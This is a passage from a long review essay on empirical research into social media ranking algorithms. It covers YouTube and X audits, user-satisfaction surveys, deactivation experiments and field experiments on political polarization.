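A recommender can also push everybody in the same direction. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) examined what YouTube offers without data about the user. In the twelve weeks before the first round of France's 2022 presidential election, the researchers' software opened YouTube's national news section more than 12,000 times in a browser with no history. Each time, it played a random video and then let autoplay choose four more. YouTube's own creators appeared more prominently than newspapers and radio stations, and far-left and far-right politicians were disproportionately visible.

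The accounts had no preferences that could explain this tilt. Other people's preferences might explain it, since a recommender learns from everyone. Politicians at the extremes may also have posted more videos or more popular ones. But most of the sceptics' studies start with users' own histories, so they can miss a tilt that was there from the beginning.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found a tilt on X. They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the American election of November 2024. In each account, a language model played one of 14 invented people and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. The accounts therefore behaved less mechanically than earlier test accounts, but the researchers still controlled who the "users" were.

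X's ranked feed showed both left-wing and right-wing accounts more right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did. It also showed right-wing accounts fewer left-leaning posts. Ranking thus created something like a filter bubble for right-wing accounts, but gave left-wing accounts more posts from the other side.

Researchers disagree even about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. YouTube put a right-leaning video at the top of the homepage for Haroon and colleagues' centrist accounts 44% of the time, and a centrist one 30%. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion with six invented users in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. The result seems to depend heavily on how researchers train the accounts and score the videos.

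### What a small average can hide

Liu and colleagues tested whether a filter bubble would change people if YouTube built one. They built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video and then chose the next from a list of four, up to a total of five videos. For some participants, the list always had two videos from each side. For others, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just watched.

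The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points as a share of what conservatives watched and rose by 6 points as a share of what liberals watched. Political attitudes hardly changed, and the largest clear effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos and showed some people increasingly extreme ones, again without a substantial effect. Altogether, 8,883 people took part.

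Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments measured the effects of an evening's viewing, not of years of it. They also could not have detected a large effect on a few people. If the slanted list had moved 2% of participants by half the length of the scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would have been 0.01, but the smallest effects the three experiments could reliably detect were about 0.02 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and conclude that their results are evidence against mass radicalization, but not against every kind of radicalization.

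The same problem affects the browsing studies. Extremist channels took up 0.5% of the video views that Chen and colleagues recorded, which makes them look unimportant on average. But a few people did almost all of that viewing, and if YouTube helped even some of them become more extreme, that may matter more than a slight change in everyone else.

### Where users' choices come from

The most important reply to the sceptics is that people's choices partly result from earlier rankings. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found this in a 2023 experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

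Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked one were following conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Among people who had previously used the ranked feed, the figure was about 10% whether or not they switched it off. The researchers conclude that people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and keep following them after it is switched off. The first comparison rests on only 556 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But anyone who later examined these users' chronological feeds would attribute the extra conservative posts entirely to the users' own choices.

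The subscriptions in Chen and colleagues' data raise the same difficulty, because some viewers may have found the channels through recommendations years earlier. The 2018 survey shows that these viewers held hostile attitudes before the recorded viewing, but it doesn't establish whether they held them before they started using YouTube.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) finds in simulations that the range of what each person consumes narrows steadily as the feedback loop runs, no matter how many of their choices come from the recommender. People who rely on it more can still look more varied than others at any one time, because they start from a wider range. A study that compares heavier and lighter users of the recommender only once would therefore miss the narrowing.

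Past ranking does not always narrow people's choices, though. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's follow suggestions, in which automated accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks than accounts that used them. A sceptic can also fairly point out that something shaped every preference, perhaps parents, schools or television. To measure the recommender's share of that influence, researchers would need to compare people who have used ranked feeds for years with similar people who haven't, and people who haven't are getting hard to find.

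### Hostility without isolation

Seeing more opposing political views may not be good for people, though both sides of the dispute over filter bubbles tend to assume it would be. In 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side of politics. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats showed no clear change. Liu and colleagues cite a different experiment suggesting that an algorithm can help people by shielding them from opposing views that would provoke a backlash.

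Petter Törnberg proposed in 2022 that social media increases hostility by taking people out of their local bubbles. Neighbours who disagree about politics may still share a church or a football team. In his model, people online meet strangers from all over the country and side with those who resemble them, until their various disagreements line up along a single division between two camps. The model is theoretical, and Bail and colleagues measured political opinions, not hostility, so neither establishes that contact with opponents makes people hate them.

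They do weaken the inference from "there is no filter bubble" to "the recommender is harmless", because it matters which of the other side's posts people see. If voters for the party that Cal mocks are likely enough to reply to his jibe, X's formula will put it at the top of their feeds too, and those feeds will become more diverse by the usual measures.

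## Do ranked feeds serve users by their own account?

If sceptics are right that people mostly get what they came for from their feeds, users should say so when asked. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about tweets, one at a time. Their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, is the most direct test so far of whether a ranking algorithm picks posts that people want to see.

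A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the participant could not read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered the same questions about all of these tweets, roughly twenty per person, in random order. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people cannot explain the results. The researchers preregistered the audit's hypotheses and planned analysis.

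Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone, where a standard deviation reflects how much tweets in the chronological feed normally vary. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

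The ranked tweets left readers feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, since companies keep whichever version of a feed brings users back.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They rated ranked tweets slightly higher than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the service, and Gauthier and colleagues later found that switching to it raised engagement. We would expect a large effect on behaviour and almost none on stated preference if the platform were misjudging what its users want.

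Overall, the result still slightly favors Twitter's ranked feed. Participants disliked the political posts the algorithm chose, so the rest of the feed must have been good enough to make up for them. The audit supports the claim that ranking served people badly on politics, but not the broader claim that they would have been happier without ranking.

Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The algorithm had already influenced whom they followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds.

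### Re-ranking the same tweets by what users said

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the ten with the most points. The new feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

The improvement favored each user's own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from the new feed having fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because users had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Even after full reflection, a user who dislikes the party that Cal mocks may say in a survey that she would like more of Cal's jibes.

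Ranking by stated preference reduced bias towards the user's own race or religion in the Facebook audit by Amanda Agan and colleagues, but increased political bias on Twitter. The Twitter result complicates the idea that bias towards one's own group comes from quick reactions. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as automatically.

When the researchers changed the rule to break ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility dropped a lot and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The pool of about twenty tweets also limited what any rule could do, since half came from the engagement-based feed. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

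Asking users about one post at a time may miss part of what they want from a feed. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first, but they judged feeds as a whole, considering factors such as the balance of perspectives. Someone could approve of each of ten like-minded posts and still not want a feed made up of them.

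### Users' values and X's "For You" feed

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their principles instead of their opinions of posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, a standard list from psychology that includes caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension then collected the posts in their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks.

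A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post from a followed account more or less likely to appear in "For You". They then ordered the 19 values by how much the algorithm favoured them and compared this order with the user's own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

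People had chosen to follow accounts that suited them. Their values correlated at 0.30 with the values in those accounts' posts, with no difference between the parties. But their values correlated at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm favoured, so among posts from accounts they followed, X tended to promote the ones that fitted their values least.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
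|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The algorithm gave the largest boost to posts about obeying rules, the security of society and tradition. It held back posts about caring, dependability and concern for people in general. Users noticed only part of this. Both groups believed the algorithm favoured values a little like their own.

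The correlation for Republicans is close to zero and changed sign in the repeat study, so only the result for Democrats is firm. Even that correlation is weak, and it is striking mainly because the correlation should be positive for a feed labeled "for you".

Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read. Someone who values caring above all may open X to read about football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) avoids this problem because participants chose which values they wanted in their feeds. The order of the resulting feeds had no correlation with that of the engagement-based feed. This suggests that X's ranking does not reflect the values users want, which is less serious than ranking against them.

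### How an angry reply brings more of the same

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People like and repost things that fit their values, but many replies are arguments. Suppose a Democrat follows a Republican senator to keep an eye on him. She never likes his posts, and X initially predicts a 1% chance that she will reply to a given post. X's ordinary reply weight is 5, so this adds 0.05 to the post's score.

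One evening she replies angrily to several of the senator's posts. X records the replies, and the model learns from them and raises its predicted chance that she will reply to the next such post to 4%. This adds 0.20 to that post's score, more than the whole score of Ana's wedding photo in the earlier example (0.178). The senator's posts now appear higher in her feed and give her more to be angry about. Each new reply confirms the model's prediction, which is accurate throughout.

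She could break the loop by marking the posts "not interested", but someone in the middle of an argument has little reason to.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded. Their influence comes from the weights, since in 2023 Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total. With the weights of August 2026, which make an ordinary reply worth ten likes, the share would be about 42%.

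This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it experimentally. Their direct evidence is also limited to 961 labelled actions from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Stanford's summary of the research, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found a negative correlation only for Democrats' replies.

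Better support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had seen the company's own data. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post in which Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. According to Bier, X reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude when it gave more weight to replies between friends in July. He published no data, and nobody has yet repeated the study on the new ranking.

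It is unclear why the effect is stronger for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content to argue with, or that Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with.

### Enjoying a feed and being glad of it

People can also have conflicting views of the same recommendation. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares an algorithm that recommended what people actually wanted with one that recommended what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But with the recommendations based on their ideal preferences, they felt better off, felt their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

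Users reported both their enjoyment and whether their time felt well spent, and the two measures favour different algorithms. Someone who thinks enjoyment is what matters could read the experiment as a defence of ranking by behaviour. The answers about paying and returning count against that reading, since people who had enjoyed themselves more were less keen to come back. These answers also suggest that a patient company could profit from serving ideal preferences, although people who say they would pay may not do so.

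People often fail to change how they use a platform even when they want to. In Princeton CITP's *Our class spent 10-days self-experimenting with social media use* (2025), many students who had changed their social media use for ten days were eager to continue, but relatively few managed it. This was an informal class exercise, so it cannot show how common the difficulty is. Experiments that pay people to stay away give firmer evidence about habit, because the payment temporarily removes the need for willpower.

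### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who left reported higher well-being. They spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. After the payments ended, they still used Facebook less than before.

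They also put a lower price on it, asking 14% less to take another break, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media*. How much this matters is open to interpretation, and the researchers changed their emphasis. The draft by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) described any tendency to overvalue Facebook as probably minor compared with the large benefit it provides. The published version instead warns that standard measures may overstate the benefit. A 14% fall leaves most of the original price, so the draft's reading still seems reasonable for people deciding on their own whether to leave.

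As experiments have grown larger, they have found smaller effects of deactivating social media on well-being. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. About a quarter of them received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week.

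Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. This is less than a quarter of the average effect of psychological interventions (0.27). Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041, but this result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Exploratory analysis suggested larger effects among Facebook users over 35 and among women under 25 on Instagram.

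*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a French experiment during the 2022 presidential election, combines its result with earlier ones and finds an average gain in well-being of 0.05 from leaving Facebook. In *Taking a break*, however, a week without Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on life satisfaction and lowered the mood of people who had used them actively. An experiment planned for 23 countries, which Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues describe in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, should show how much the effect varies.

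These experiments provide little evidence about ranking in particular, because people who leave Facebook lose friends' news and event invitations along with the ranked feed. They may not even measure the effect of leaving social media. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so that result compares Instagram with its substitutes. Participants also left while everyone they knew stayed on the platform, so the experiments don't measure what would happen if their friends left too.

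### Wishing that everyone would leave

Leaving alone could be unpleasant even for someone who would be happier if the platform did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, separate the two cases. Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a platform when a share X of others use it, and u(0, X) what they get from staying off it. Then:

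**value of using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)**

**value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)**

Most research measures only the first. For instance, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,923 Americans and found that the average user wanted between $78 (for X) and $101 (for Facebook) to give up a platform for a month. If people find it painful to stay off a platform because everyone else is on it, this method counts that pain as a benefit of the platform.

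Bursztyn and colleagues measured both values among more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked again, assuming the researchers had also asked all the other participants at the same university to deactivate for pay. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants, including themselves, off the platform. Real money depended on the answers. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) adds the average with non-users included.

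| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Users leave when others have offers to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone leaves: users' answers | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves: users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user gains $55 in value from using the app while others use it, but is still $24 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it would leave that user $79 worse off than if it did not exist. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

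Some sources, such as UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), still give the first estimates for TikTok, which were $59 and $28. The revision matters little compared with the participation rate. Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to give up an app for a month may like it less than others do.

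The researchers also promised to carry out the collective shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that scepticism about the offer did not cause the result.

Some students may have disapproved of other people's scrolling. As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions about map apps, and students wanted those to exist. That answer rules out a general dislike of technology companies, but students may still have disliked social media for reasons unrelated to being left out.

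Users can be caught in this kind of trap even if the recommender gives each of them the best possible feed. Most could still wish the platform didn't exist, because a good feed can't remove the disadvantage of being the only one absent. The result also weakens the argument that ranked feeds must be good for people because they keep coming back to them. Continued use is poor evidence of benefit if many regular users would pay to have the platform shut down.

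### What people say about feeds in general

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

A critic could conclude that platforms impose ranked feeds on a public that does not want them, and a defender could reply that the people who know these feeds best like them. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. But they may have become heavy users because they already liked ranked feeds.

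Age could also produce the pattern, since Sky TG24 notes that age is strongly linked to a preference for chronological feeds. Suppose half of younger people and a fifth of older people prefer algorithmic feeds, however much they use them. If younger people make up 80% of the heaviest users and 20% of everyone else, 44% of the heaviest users and 26% of the others will prefer algorithmic feeds. These figures are very close to the poll's, even though heavy use has no effect on anyone's opinion in this example.

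The poll is also in tension with the Twitter audit, whose participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall when they weren't asked to choose a type of feed. People may dislike the idea of an algorithm more than its results, or may be thinking of the worst posts it has shown them. The two groups also consisted of different people with different platforms in mind.

The same people answer differently depending on the question. In the student experiment, 60% of TikTok users were willing to pay for everyone to be off the app, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% were willing to pay and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The price people put on using a platform also depends on the question. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports that people would pay far less to use a platform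 than they would demand to stop using it.

A survey can therefore show that a feed differs from what people say they want, but not that they would be better off with the feed they describe. That difference is enough to refute a company that treats engagement as proof of satisfaction. Many people say they do not want toxic posts, yet hiding them for six weeks seemed to make users more anxious and depressed. To test whether a feed chosen by survey is better for people, researchers would have to give it to randomly selected users for several months and compare how they and other users fared, including anyone who had stopped using the platform.

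## Do ranking algorithms change political attitudes?

A feed can change people's political attitudes without their noticing, so asking users what they think of their feed doesn't show whether it has changed them. Since 2020, researchers have altered the real feeds of tens of thousands of Americans for ten days to several months, and compared their political attitudes with those of people whose feeds were left alone. Some experiments found no change and others found a small one.

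Most of the studies measured affective polarization on the usual 0-to-100 scale of warmth, whose points are called degrees. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so a change of one or two degrees equals roughly two to three years of that rise.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

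Meta worked with outside academics on three experiments during the 2020 presidential campaign. According to Nyhan and colleagues, who ran one of them, the academics took no money, had the final say over the analysis and the text, and did not need Meta's approval to publish. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* points out that the academics could test only changes Meta had agreed to beforehand.

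In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their affective polarization, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

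In the second experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Polarization again did not change significantly, but people's knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Cunningham's (2023) review of all three experiments.

Nyhan and colleagues ran the third experiment, which tested whether echo chambers polarize people. For three months, they reduced how much about half of their 23,377 participants saw on Facebook from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. Such sources made up 36% of these users' feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. The share from sources without a clear leaning rose from 26% to 36%, and the share from the other side rose from 21% to 28%. These users spent about as long on Facebook as before, and they were more likely than the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.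 None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed significantly. The researchers also found no significant effects in 272 preregistered comparisons within subgroups, such as people of different ideologies.

The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it because increasing it might have harmed people. They acknowledge that increasing it could still polarize people, even though reducing it did not make them less polarized.

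Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who wrote that the changes "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". Cunningham objects to such summaries because they leave out how small an effect the researchers could have detected. The experiments could only rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Among the people whom Stray and colleagues surveyed in 2024, one standard deviation in the gap between the parties was 35 degrees, so 0.03 standard deviations is about one degree, or nearly two years of the long-term rise. The experiments are good evidence against large effects over a few months, but they don't rule out small ones.

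### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures. They were meant to slow the spread of viral posts and restrain inflammatory ones around the election. Guess and colleagues did not mention them in their paper. In 2024, other researchers pointed out in a letter to *Science* that the control group had therefore not been using Facebook's normal algorithm.

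This matters most for the experiment with chronological feeds, which have no ranking to adjust. Suppose Facebook's usual ranking widened the gap between the parties by two degrees compared with a chronological feed, and the emergency measures halved that increase. Guess and colleagues would have been looking for a difference of one degree, about the smallest they could detect. Their finding that people with chronological feeds saw more from untrustworthy sources is also harder to interpret, because Meta may have been suppressing those sources in the ranked feed more than usual.

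In the other two experiments, both groups had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures presumably affected them about equally. Those comparisons are still fair, but both groups used a version of Facebook with less of the content that people worry about.

Who knew about the measures is also in dispute. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Nobody has shown that the measures hid a large effect. Outsiders would find that difficult to show because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports.

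### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who were used to it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X, without the company's help, that also introduced ranking to people who had been using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned participants to the ranked or the chronological feed. Of the 4,965 who completed the experiment, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one.

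| | Kept chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Kept ranked feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events and found that switching the ranked feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect, and the confidence interval excludes a shift back to the left of more than about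 0.03 standard deviations.

The second and third columns of the table are very similar. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, people who had previously avoided it gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. The fourth column is also close to the third, so switching the ranked feed off did not change people's views back. We would expect both results if ranking changes something quickly and the change lasts after the ranking stops.

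Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the list of accounts people follow. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. Those who had switched would therefore have kept seeing many of these posts even with the algorithm off.

The same mechanism could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political attitudes. By 2020, Facebook had been ranking posts for about a decade, and its users had built up their friends, pages and groups during that time. Guess and colleagues changed the order of posts from these sources but left the sources in place. If ranking had already affected people's politics by influencing whom they followed, three months of chronological order would not have undone it.

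However, this explanation works only for opinions about policy and current events. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the ranked feed on or off did not change affective polarization, the outcome that gets the most attention. This result is consistent with the Meta researchers' finding and provides no evidence that Facebook's ranking had made people dislike the other party in the years before 2020.

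The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off could also come from differences between the two groups of users. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. Someone who takes the trouble to turn an algorithm off may react to it differently from someone who never thinks about it. The effect of switching on was also measured only among people who had chosen the chronological feed, so it may not apply to the three-quarters of participants who were already using the ranked feed.

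Gauthier and colleagues see further support in a 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook became less politically polarized. Leaving removes the accounts people follow as well as the ranking, so it should have effects that switching off the ranking does not. But Cunningham points out that much of the 2018 result came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook would be expected to change the answers. Without this question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant, and neither of the experiment's two measures of affective polarization changed clearly.

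The shift to the right reflects what X was promoting in 2023. The ranked feed contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in attitudes, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, since the most engaging political posts on X at the time were conservative. If so, the same kind of algorithm could push people to the left on a platform where left-wing posts get the most engagement.

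### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranked feed and moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that sent the political posts in their feeds to a language model, which identified attacks on political opponents and antidemocratic attitudes such as support for political violence. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

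After ten days, people who had seen fewer of the posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who had seen more felt colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The Decoder reports that the shift was about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years.

This is the clearest evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, because the researchers changed one thing and the effect reversed when they reversed the change. Participants knew the researchers would alter their feeds but not in which direction, though some may have guessed from what they saw. Ten days is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, hold steady or fade as people got used to the new feed.

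People in the experiment with fewer hostile posts in their feeds also spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, so a platform might not make the change on its own.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether other kinds of ranking could reduce polarization, and whether any effect would last longer than a few days. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two algorithms of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five to each participant's Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or left the feeds as they were. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

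Two of the algorithms moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. This is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved of by people who usually disagree. The fifth added articles from 95 reliable news organizations.

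In the table, polarization and experience are in standard deviations and time is in minutes a day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| New ranking | Polarization | Time on X | Time on Facebook | Good experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.025 |
| Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | **−0.042** | **+0.48** | **−0.37** | −0.016 |
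| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | **+0.36** | **−0.46** | **−0.064** |
| Posts both parties should value | −0.011 | **−0.51** | +0.06 | −0.010 |
| Added news | **−0.044** | +0.19 | **−0.38** | **−0.068** |

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. This included a fall of about 1.5 degrees, from an average of roughly 40, in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other. People felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own, in about equal measure. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who got extra news.

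All five estimates for polarization point in the same direction, but the evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. The fall in the combined index is statistically significant, but the 1.5-degree change on its own is just short of significance, with a confidence interval from about zero to three degrees. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes. If none of the algorithms had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in five. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the effect shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant.

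The experiment lasted six months, but participants answered the attitude surveys before it ended. The new rankings started between early September and late October. The first survey took place in the week before the election on 5 November, when some respondents had been using their new Facebook feed for little more than a week. The second took place in mid-January, when the earliest changes had been running for just over four months, and only 3,739 people answered it.

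#### The cost in time and enjoyment

The paper's full title describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The researchers report that daily time rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%) but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (11%). Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement therefore fell on two of the three platforms.

Even the rise on X may apply to only some of the algorithms. On every platform, the paper gives virtually the same figures for all five algorithms together as for the two that move constructive posts up. But a simple average of the five on X would be a rise of only about 0.13 minutes, so the headline figures probably describe those two algorithms alone.

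Researchers don't know why people would spend more time on X and less on Facebook. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that a calmer one came as a relief. But Piccardi and colleagues found that people spent less time on X when they saw fewer hostile posts, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no clear change in time spent there when they hid toxic posts. Stray and colleagues may have gotten a different result because they promoted constructive posts as well as demoting hostile ones.

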